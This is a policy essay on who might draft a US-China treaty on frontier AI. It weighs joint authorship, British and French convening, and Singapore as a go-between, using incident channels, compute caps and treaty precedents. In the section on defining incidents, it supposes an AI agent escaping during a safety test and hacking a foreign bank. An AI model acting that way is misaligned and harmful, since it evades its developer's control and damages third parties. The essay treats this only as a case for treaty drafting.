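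Whether the exchange promised for November took place depends on what counts as an exchange. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggests that the White House had the Shenzhen summit in mind when it set the date. If so, the presidents' conversation about AI fulfilled the promise. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) referred to the "next round" of the dialogue, which sounds more like officials meeting with an agenda. The public record does not confirm such a meeting, and neither Trump nor Bessent mentioned one in their reported remarks after the summit.

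A fourth meeting should follow in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. The known agenda is about trade, and AsiaOne reports that the meeting will apparently make the final decision on tariff cuts and settle the fate of a tariff truce. Nobody has announced an AI text for it. Because the dialogue is part of the trade consultations, AI could easily be added to the agenda, but tariffs could just as easily leave no time for it.

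### The case for writing it together

The argument for joint authorship has three premises:

1. An agreement that lacks either government will fail.
2. Each government will accept only a text that it helped to write.
3. Their interests overlap enough for them to write one.

The first two premises imply that a working agreement requires the United States and China to write the text together, and the third is that they can. None is obviously false, but all are much more convincing for some kinds of agreement than for others.

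#### Does an agreement need both?

An incident channel between the United States and China needs both governments, but a rights-based convention can start without either. A limit on frontier training also needs both, each for a different reason, because of the gap in computing power between them.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. These figures are a rough guide, because the dataset covered only a fraction of the world's capacity and they date from March 2025. On these figures, a treaty joined by every country except China would cover about 85% of the computing power, compared with about 25% for one joined by every country except the United States.

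Of the two countries, only the United States is indispensable by that measure. But an American president is very unlikely to accept a limit that China is free to ignore, so leaving China out would probably mean losing the United States. China's influence in the negotiations comes largely from what the US government fears China will do, and this would be true even if its share were smaller. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that has published its own draft treaty, also puts the two governments at the centre.

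So the first premise holds for a halt, and probably for any strict limit on capabilities. It's weaker for a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, which could do some good if most countries joined but one large power did not.

#### Do they have to be the authors?

The second premise looks too strong, and the history of the incident channel is evidence against it. Bessent proposed the channel on 20 September, and by 26 September China had announced its agreement to the American idea, although it described the idea in its own words. Both countries also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the British hosts had prepared. These cases are limited evidence, because neither text required anyone to give up anything.

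Each government seems to need the power to block wording it dislikes. Any negotiation that runs on consensus provides that power, whoever writes the draft. If Singapore or an expert chair wrote a first draft and the United States and China could both strike out what they disliked, they would have a say without being joint authors.

There is still a practical reason to have US and Chinese officials draft the text. Some clauses depend on secret facts, such as how each military uses AI or which incidents each country's companies have not disclosed. An outside drafter could easily propose a reporting duty that one side already knows it would have to break immediately, and might never learn why that side kept objecting.

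#### Do their interests overlap enough?

Bessent is the American official most closely involved in the AI talks and also one of the most outspoken about the AI race with China. In June he said the biggest AI risk to the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Less than two weeks before he proposed the alert system, he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

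He doesn't seem to see a contradiction, and there need not be one. After Shenzhen he argued that the military agreement has nothing to do with competition. He has a point, since neither keeping a person involved in launching an attack nor having a phone line makes anyone's next model worse. The two sides' interests overlap wherever an accident on one side would hurt the other and the precaution wouldn't set either back in the race.

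Exchanging test methods would be harder to agree on. It would help both sides notice dangerous models, but the other side could also use a good test for, say, hacking ability as a development target, and the results would show which side is ahead and by how much. The two sides' interests overlap even less on a limit on development. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely, but sees an opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

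The computing gap makes a slowdown difficult to negotiate. Suppose the United States has 75 units of computing power and China has 15, as in the estimate above, and they want to cap the total.

- With an equal cap of 15, the United States gives up 80% of its computing power and China gives up nothing.
- If both cut by half, they end up with 37.5 and 7.5. The American lead is still five to one, and China would have signed a treaty that makes it permanent.

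Naval powers faced this problem in 1922, when a treaty limited American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan accepted the ratio but resented its smaller share, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

A cap on the size of each training run would be easier to win support for than a cap on each country's total computing. The United States could still do five times as much as China with its chips, including running more experiments and serving more customers, but neither country could do the largest and riskiest training runs. American companies would still give up the advantage they have spent the most to build. This is probably the most promising form of joint limit, but it would require Washington to accept something that Trump said in Shenzhen he would not allow.

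#### The November chip rule

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips, with a rule that also covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit between Trump and Xi.

The summit went ahead despite this and produced the military understanding. It seems the September decision to keep export controls out of the AI talks made that possible. Two governments can run an incident channel even while they are in dispute over chips.

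A treaty limiting computing power can't do the same, because chips would be its subject. China would ask why it should accept a limit on training while the United States is also restricting the hardware. The United States would have to decide whether to relax the controls in return for inspections, and Bessent's comments suggest it doesn't want to. He told CNBC that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the proper chip restrictions would be in place.

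The rule may also make a future treaty harder to check. When a Chinese company trains a model on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, the data centre's operator and the host government can learn a lot about the computing it uses. If the company loses access to such data centres, it is more likely to train on Chinese chips at home, where outsiders see less. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 were already scarce as the country built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls may preserve the American lead for years. But they may also leave treaty inspectors with a less accurate count of China's computing capacity.

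#### What is an incident?

The incident channel is the closest thing the two governments have to a joint text. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. It adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

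Consider three events that might or might not count:

- During a safety test, an American company's AI agent escapes onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese bank.
- Criminals use a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals.
- A company finds, before release, that its new model can design a dangerous virus.

The agent that attacks the bank seems a clear case. The hospital attack also involves a Chinese model, but the developer may know less about it than the victims do, and if the attackers worked for a government, that government would be very unlikely to report itself. Nothing has happened yet with the virus, so "incident" is an odd word for it, although it might be the most useful warning of the three.

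A hotline agreement can be vague about when to call because the sender decides. A treaty that obliges states to report has to define what must be reported, so that others can establish when a state has failed to do so. The 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified the telegraph and radio circuits in an annex and let each side decide when to use them. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war.

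The AI version could follow the 1971 wording, which defines an incident by what it might lead to and so avoids listing every kind of accident. An AI clause could cover any event in which a model acts outside its developer's control and could cause serious harm in the other country. That would include the bank case, exclude the hospitals, and leave the virus to a separate duty to share dangerous test results. Both governments could object to the word "serious", but the clause would take only a page or two to draft. Whether they manage to draft it would be better evidence of whether they can be joint authors than another summit would be.

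#### Would anyone else sign?

Even if the United States and China agreed on a text, other states might reject it because they had no part in writing it. That would not matter for the channel, but the effect on a limit on computing power would depend on which states refused. The Netherlands makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and several Gulf states are building very large data centres. A halt would be much less effective if these places ignored it, but it could work without most of the countries that have no large data centres.

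The objection is strongest against a finished treaty presented for signature. It is weaker against a joint first draft that other states can amend, although they would have to trust that the two countries would accept amendments. Smaller states could also see an advantage in such a draft, because if the superpowers have already settled their differences, other states don't need to spend years on a text that one superpower will refuse to join.

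The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began on 24 August 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts to a disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it, and filled it in the following January. Under pressure from states without nuclear weapons, they also strengthened the promises on peaceful nuclear technology and added an article committing the parties to negotiate on disarmament. The UN General Assembly endorsed the result in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India never joined. A two-power draft can therefore win over most of the world if the two powers make concessions, but the precedent is less encouraging for AI. The treaty mainly restricted other countries, since the two superpowers kept their own weapons,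 whereas a limit on frontier AI would bind the countries that drafted it first. The superpowers also worked from principles that the General Assembly had adopted in 1965, and AI has no equivalent. Inspectors could measure uranium and plutonium, but anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours. Finally, no private company owned the warheads, so neither government had to consult its most valuable firms about the draft.

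## The United Kingdom and France as convenors

If the United States and China won't start a draft together, another government can invite them to a meeting and present one. Britain and France have both tried this with AI. Each hosted a summit and prepared a non-binding declaration for it.

Convening power is the ability to get governments to attend a voluntary meeting on a subject the convenor chose. The convenor also gains power over the text when it circulates the first draft and the participants have little time or reason to rewrite it. But governments that dislike the result can decline to sign, so a convenor tends to have the most say over wording that imposes little on any of them.

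### Bletchley and Paris

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Rishi Sunak's government limited it to the severe risks from the most capable models and invited China despite objections from within his own party. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that British officials had prepared. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and set out to identify the risks they shared and build policies to deal with them. They also accepted that their approaches might differ "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which makes it hard to see how any government could have broken the declaration.

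The Bletchley summit led to more than its declaration required. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, Yoshua Bengio led a scientific report that the summit had commissioned, and companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul six months later. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. This agreement was probably the summit's most practical outcome, but Britain secured it without China, one of the two governments that a treaty on frontier AI would need most.

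France held its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair, and widened the subject beyond safety. Its statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI covered access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and competition between companies. A short passage dealt with safety, and much of it praised the earlier summits. About sixty countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A redraft that satisfied Britain on security might well have annoyed the United States even more.

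The change of president probably explains the American refusal to sign the Paris declaration better than its broader subject does, though two summits are too few to be sure. President Biden had signed an order on AI safety two days before Bletchley, and President Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit. China signed both declarations, which suggests that the American signature is now the harder one for a convenor to get.

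The United Kingdom and France controlled the agendas of the summits they hosted, but neither got a government to accept a limit it would otherwise have refused. A treaty on frontier AI would consist largely of such limits.

### What the British institute can do

Britain's best claim to a part in drafting is the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. It has over a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British figure, which implies roughly $80 million for the British institute. The latest Budget added £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence together, but that money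 also has to fund protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

The institute can test AI companies' claims about their models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could discover unknown software flaws. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Liz Kendall (2026) said that the institute had tested the model and verified the claim. She added that other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since shown similar capabilities.

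Experience of this kind matters to a drafter. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. The drafters would have to specify whether testers switch off the model's own safeguards, whether anyone defends the network during the test, how much access the model starts with and how many attempts it gets. Any of these conditions could determine whether a borderline model passes or fails. A diplomat working without people who run such tests could easily leave out all four.

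The drafters would also need a way to revise the test. If they had written a clause in early April for models that can find unknown software flaws, intending it to apply only to Mythos Preview, it would probably have applied to GPT-5.5 too by the end of the month.

The institute has less to offer on limits to computing power, which depend on counting chips and inspecting data centres. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, argue that Britain should develop the technology to verify a slowdown agreement between the United States and China. They compare it to a speed camera, since each side would need to know that the other was keeping to the limit. The idea is sensible, but Britain does not currently have this technology.

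The institute's other weakness is that the US government can cut off its access to models. According to Coleman and Lawrence, it was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos before release. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Brookings's *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Coleman and Lawrence write that the controls cut off the institute too, and that British access was restricted for three weeks. The technical adviser with the best record outside the United States therefore needs Washington's permission to do part of its job. A treaty that relied on British testers would need to give them a right of access that no single party could withdraw.

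### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and this gives it more influence over a text than a one-off summit would. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the presiding country runs the meetings and prepares the leaders' declaration. The United States and China are both members. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the leaders' summit in November 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails for it:

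- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could become treaty clauses fairly quickly. The last guardrail is an aspiration. The one on control would be very hard to draft, though it looks simple. The institute's directors, who advise the government, wrote in a letter that Burnham asked them to publish that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, nobody could certify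 that such a system met the requirement. A strict reading would then come close to halting the development of more capable systems, while a loose one would let developers certify themselves.

Britain has begun to contribute to the substance of an agreement as well as provide a venue. The government promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the G20 meets in Miami this December. If other members start negotiating from those standards, Britain will have used its presidency to gain real influence over the wording. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suspects that Burnham's timetable could shift dramatically, judging by the prime minister's first four months in office.

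The United States is the main obstacle. Before the Miami summit, a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to establish new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A compact consisting of shared test methods and incident reports, with no new institution, would avoid the official's objection, though perhaps not Trump's.

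Burnham could also go ahead without the United States, as the other G20 leaders did in November 2025 when they adopted a declaration at the Johannesburg summit despite a US boycott. But that is a poor model for frontier AI because the leading companies are American.

### Can Britain be an honest broker?

According to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), Burnham has pitched Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. Britain's close ties to the United States make that role difficult. It shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance and belongs to Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Chatham House says in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) that British dependence on US technology runs "extremely deep", with most of the computing power and the frontier models still in the United States.

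Britain sometimes defies Washington. It has kept its tax on digital services, and in June 2026 it banned under-16s from social media despite American pressure over online rules. But both are domestic policies, and on security Britain has usually ended up closer to the American position. In 2020, after the United States restricted Huawei's supply of chips, Britain ordered its telecoms companies to remove the Chinese firm's equipment from their 5G networks. Chinese officials will remember this if a British chair proposes a limit on computing power.

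China has still been willing to deal with Britain. It attended the Bletchley summit and signed a British text, and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, visited Beijing in January 2026. Britain probably has enough standing with China to chair a discussion of test methods, where China would lose little from a biased chair, but it seems to have too little to chair one on chips.

In Kydd's account of mediation, a government believes bad news about its rival when it comes from a friend. Because Britain is sympathetic to the United States, Washington might believe a British warning that China would not yield. But Britain would need to know what China would accept, and its contacts are much weaker in Beijing than in Washington.

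### The case for leading middle powers

Kendall set out a different role for Britain in her speech on 28 April 2026 at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. She said five companies now control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. She didn't name them, but they are almost certainly all American. In response, she proposed backing British companies and working more closely with other middle powers, including on standards for how people use AI. She insisted this would not weaken the relationship with the United States.

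Kendall also rejected calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests. She argued that a pause would let other nations exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. This is a good argument against Britain stopping alone, but a much weaker one against a treaty under which the others stop too, which she did not discuss. Even so, her remarks would give governments that want a halt reason to doubt Britain as a drafter.

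Kendall no longer holds the job. Burnham abolished her department in July and moved most of its work to a new business ministry under Jonathan Reynolds. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*). Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI himself. On 30 November he warned that the world is near "a dangerous tipping point", a very different tone from Kendall's in April, but like her, he hasn't called for a pause.

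Outside government, Chatham House argued in *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them. Its July article gives some of the reasons: Britain can't outbuild either superpower, dozens of countries share its worries about dependence, and the AI Security Institute gives it "international standing that capital cannot buy". Coleman and Lawrence add that Britain is a natural convenor for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, democracies that control key points in the AI supply chain.

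There are at least three problems with this plan.

- **Leading a bloc gives Britain a side.** Coleman and Lawrence want Britain to use its expertise as leverage to secure guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI. That's a reasonable national aim, but a country seeking a reward from Washington is an odd choice of neutral chair.
- **Washington may object.** A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, would tell recipients that Pax Silica membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that this wording is broad enough to cover groups that have nothing to do with China. The letter was only a draft, and it's unclear whether anyone sent it.
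- **Others may not want to follow.** Britain left the EU in 2020, and the European states it would most like to lead already have a large organisation that makes rules on AI.

The first problem is the most serious for drafting, because Burnham also wants Britain to be a broker. If Britain drafted a text with friendly states while acting as broker, China would have an easy reason to stay away. Britain could perhaps do the two jobs one after the other, settling a technical text with friendly states and then handing it to a more neutral chair.

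### France

France can offer much less technical capacity than the United Kingdom. Its evaluation institute, INESIA, was set up in early 2025 and links existing public bodies instead of employing a large staff of its own. INESIA's public record of testing unreleased models is much thinner than the British institute's.

France has Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, so French officials can consult engineers who train them. But Mistral also gives France a stake in what an agreement restricts. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in resisting binding EU rules on general-purpose models while Mistral was lobbying against them. Other governments might wonder whether a French draft would set its limits just above whatever Mistral was building. Mistral also does not make France independent of the United States. Brookings points to the company's growing reliance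 on Nvidia hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

France has a somewhat stronger claim to neutrality than Britain. It belongs to NATO but not to Five Eyes, and it at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. The EU joined anyway in late June 2026, so France's opposition is better evidence of its preferences than of its influence. In May 2024 President Emmanuel Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance, which gives France a written starting point with China that Britain lacks.

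Macron also appointed Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, as his special envoy to organise the Paris summit. An envoy with direct access to the president can settle a disputed phrase in a day, while ministries that share a subject often take weeks. But such access was not enough to get the United States or Britain to sign the summit's declaration.

EU law places a further limit on France that doesn't apply to Britain. Member states generally can't conclude an international agreement on their own if it could affect common EU rules, and the EU already has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. France could therefore convene talks and suggest wording, but the European Commission would expect to negotiate much of a treaty on civilian AI.

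France might be the better host for a meeting that China has to attend, but Britain is clearly better placed to draft a clause on model testing. French voters choose a new president in April 2027 and Macron can't stand again, so a process that depends on his personal contacts with Xi has about five months to produce something.

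## Singapore as a go-between for the United States and China

A go-between is a state that both rivals trust enough to carry proposals between them and try out wording in private before anyone has put forward a draft. Britain and France, by contrast, would each bring a draft under their own name. Unlike a neutral state, which may have no ties to either rival, a go-between needs good ties to both so that it knows whom to contact.

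A Singaporean diplomat could test wording with both governments without either having to propose it. Suppose Chinese officials could accept a duty to report any event in which an AI model escapes its developer's control, but fear that proposing it would look like an admission. They mention the wording to the diplomat, who presents it in Washington as her own idea. American officials strike out two words, and she takes the new version back to Beijing. If Chinese officials agree to it, a drafter has a sentence that both sides will accept, and if they don't, neither government has made an offer it must withdraw.

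Singapore is the obvious candidate for a go-between. US forces use its bases, and China has been its largest trading partner for over a decade. It has also spent two years getting American and Chinese AI experts to agree on a text, though a treaty would be much harder to agree on.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. About ten weeks earlier, the United States and Britain had declined to sign the Paris declaration. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the Singapore text, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

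The result was *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A committee of eight prepared a draft from existing research agendas and sent it to every participant for comment. The writers then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, keeping the points on which researchers broadly agreed. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as staff of Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers to anything.

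Singapore repeated the exercise in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added a section on how societies can withstand AI failures and a companion report on managing AI agents. Chinese institutions also had a larger part in this edition, as the membership of each edition's leading committee shows.

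| Members' institutions | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 4 |
| China | 2 | 5 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 14 |

None of the five writing coordinators in 2025 worked for a Chinese institution, but one of the three lead writers in 2026 came from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. People from Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

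Both editions exclude research on AI policy, which is probably a large reason so many people could agree. Neither sets limits on what developers may do. Two contributors in 2026 came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, but apparently nobody came from a US federal agency. The Consensus is therefore better evidence of Singapore's access to American companies and scientists than of its access to the White House.

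A drafter could still use parts of the document. The 2026 edition calls for research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing secrets. Any limit on training runs would need such hardware. The edition's glossary defines artificial superintelligence as "AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level", the same definition as in the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues say that their definitions only specify how the document uses each term. But Washington and Beijing can't agree on what to call their dialogue, and this definition comes from a text that experts from both countries worked on. Offering it to the two governments would be a typical job for a go-between.

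### Testing and translation

Singapore's AI safety institute co-leads testing for the international network of AI safety institutes. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes one joint exercise that tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. It covered five kinds of harm, such as violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore's institute also worked with South Korea's to test whether AI agents could do routine work without leaking data (Singapore AISI, 2026).

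These tests matter to anyone who uses AI in a language other than English, but they are some way from what a treaty on dangerous capabilities would need. Britain's work on unreleased models is much closer. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in May that countries like hers may never control the frontiers of AI development (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). She also said that governments are "sunk" if they don't have enough technical understanding to ask the right questions.

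Mapping AI governance frameworks onto each other is more routine work, but it may be more useful to a go-between. It means taking each requirement in one document, finding the nearest equivalent in the other and recording the gaps. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that Singapore's media and technology regulator and the Chinese academy have finished mapping their frameworks. Singapore had already mapped its own testing framework, AI Verify, onto the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

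Together, the two exercises could let an official trace an American requirement on, say, human oversight through Singapore's version to the Chinese one. But the American and Chinese terms could be far apart even if each roughly matches Singapore's. The frameworks also cover responsible use of AI in business, while a treaty would have to cover models that nobody should build or release. Still, officials who have done this work know where the two vocabularies differ, and few other governments can offer people with that experience.

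### ASEAN's rules and trade agreements

Singapore has also written AI rules with its neighbours. It chairs the working group on AI governance of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations Office* (Teo, 2026) credits Singapore with leading work on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics. The guide is voluntary. According to the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*, ASEAN has historically relied on roadmaps, declarations and working groups because its members have little in common politically or economically.

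Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that blocs such as ASEAN are moving fast enough to "make rules stick" while superpower rivalry stalls global rules. Huxiu's Chinese summary (2026) of the article gives the main example, the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a forthcoming treaty-level document with terms on AI governance. On this argument, a trade agreement makes rules binding because a state that breaks them risks losing market access.

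How much a binding treaty commits its parties to on AI depends on the wording of its AI clause. Singapore's digital agreement with Australia has firm rules on data flows but, according to Huxiu, treats AI as an area for cooperation. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Singapore wrote with Chile and New Zealand in 2020, says that the parties "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for responsible AI, so it would be very hard to show that a government had breached that clause.

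These agreements contain little language that could be reused in a treaty on frontier AI. But China applied in 2021 to join the one with Chile and New Zealand, so it has been willing to start from a text that Singapore helped write. The United States has not applied.

### Chairs from Singapore

Singapore also produces people who finish treaties. Two of them, Tommy Koh and Rena Lee, presided over very large negotiations on the sea.

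In the late 1970s, before he became president of the UN conference on the law of the sea, Koh led its group on how much companies should pay an international authority for mining the deep seabed. Delegations could not agree, partly because nobody knew how profitable such mining would be. Koh used a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how different payments would affect the profits of a hypothetical mine. The results exposed problems in proposals from both rich and poor countries, and Koh drew on these results to write compromise texts. The model gave him the kind of independent source of information that Fey and Ramsay think a mediator needs.

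Koh became president of the conference in 1981, just as the new Reagan administration was reconsidering the whole treaty. In the last weeks of the talks he added concessions, including protection for companies that had already invested in exploring the seabed, and persuaded delegations to withdraw most of their amendments. The conference adopted the treaty in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it. In 1994 states largely rewrote the rules on seabed mining to meet industrial countries' objections, but the United States has still not joined the treaty.

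Lee presided over the talks on the high seas treaty from 2018 to 2023. Delegations asked her for a draft in 2019, and she revised it repeatedly as they argued over protected areas and how to share the benefits of marine genetic resources. In March 2023 she kept them negotiating through a final night and the following day until they had a text, then announced that its substance was no longer open to negotiation. The United States and China both signed the treaty on 20 September 2023, the day it opened for signature, but the United States has not ratified it.

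Much of this skill would carry over to AI, because a chair in any field has to judge when delegations are ready for a text and when to stop accepting changes to it. Koh's use of the mining model also suggests how a chair who is not an AI expert could handle negotiations over a threshold for training runs. The chair could find a tool that lets every delegation test the number it proposes and that can expose flaws in any delegation's proposal.

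Some of it would not carry over to AI. The law of the sea covered so many subjects that a state could give way on mining and gain on fishing or the passage of warships. An agreement on frontier AI would offer fewer trades, unless it also dealt with access to chips and models. The 1982 vote is a more serious warning. Koh was about as good a chair as the UN has had, but the United States still voted against the treaty because of its rules for a valuable American industry.

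The closest precedent for AI is a UN working group on cybersecurity that Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN, chaired between 2021 and 2025. Its members included the United States, China and Russia. The group worked by consensus and produced no treaty, but it set up a global directory of officials whom governments can contact after a serious cyber incident. A wider version of the AI incident channel could begin in the same way.

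### Singapore's own stake

Singapore's heavy dependence on the United States for chips may limit its role as a go-between, which requires being able to displease both sides a little. In November 2026, new US rules began requiring companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for export licences for advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Washington had put Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk that chips would end up in China.

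The suspicion has some basis. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, a local company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Teo was talking to US officials about the new licences while that investigation continued.

Two weeks later the tone was friendlier. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, described Singapore as a benchmark for trusted data centres and was "very impressed" with its cooperation on the new export rules. This is good for Singapore's data centres but less good for its role as a go-between, because to Beijing, cooperating with the rules looks like helping to enforce them against China.

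Singapore's other ties also lean towards the United States. It has bought F-35 fighters and extended an agreement on US use of its bases to 2035, though it is not a treaty ally. It has also been in Pax Silica from the start. In January Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), presented the group's first meeting mainly as a business opportunity. The Chinese-backed organisation WAICO has invited Singapore too. In September MDDI (2026) told parliament that the government was still considering the invitation, and that comparing individual initiatives one to one was "less meaningful" than looking at the whole relationship with each partner.

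Joining WAICO would make Singapore look more balanced, but it could harm the country if Washington ever enforces the view, in the draft State Department letter, that Pax Silica members should avoid conflicting initiatives. Singapore's policy seems to be to stay undecided for as long as possible, which is sensible for a state that wants both sides to keep consulting it.

Chinese technology companies in Singapore cause further trouble. Both the United States and China disregard a company's Singaporean base when they care enough about the company. TikTok has one of its two headquarters in Singapore, yet American politicians kept treating it as Chinese. The AI company Manus moved there from China in 2025, but Beijing still opened a review when Meta agreed to buy it.

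Singapore could still be a go-between on some clauses. For example, it has no obvious reason to favour either side's definition of an incident. It would be a poor go-between on a clause about chips, because it needs American permission to buy them and earns money from Chinese customers who want to use them.

### Whether either side needs a messenger

Washington and Beijing now talk about AI directly, and they settled the outline of their incident channel in six days without any known help. When two governments can already reach each other, sending a simple question through a go-between adds delay and a chance of error.

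Direct contact between the two governments sometimes breaks down, though. In July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could halt it too, and a third government that knew both sides' latest wording would then be valuable. Singapore could also test proposed wording with other countries. If the two powers agreed on a definition of an incident, for example, Singapore could find out whether Indonesia or Brazil would accept it before it appeared in a wider treaty.

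Singapore's ministers have shown plenty of interest in AI agreements during 2026 but have not publicly offered to mediate between the United States and China. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong came closest in November, when he said after meeting Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang that Singapore wanted to build bridges and would have "many opportunities" to do so as ASEAN's chair in 2027. In September, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on China that countries needed common ground on evaluation, safeguards, incident reporting and communication so that "competition does not become recklessness" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). That is a reasonable agenda for a go-between, but Tan did not offer Singapore for the role.

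Singapore may want something different from a private deal between the United States and China. Wong also warned against a "G3" world order after the United States, China and Russia held a three-way summit. Balakrishnan told the UN that a durable approach must give every state a meaningful stake, according to Garekar. If Singapore helped the two largest powers settle AI between themselves, it would be building much the kind of order that Wong dislikes. Both governments know that Singapore has good reason to steer a private deal towards the UN, because small states are safer when rules apply to everyone.

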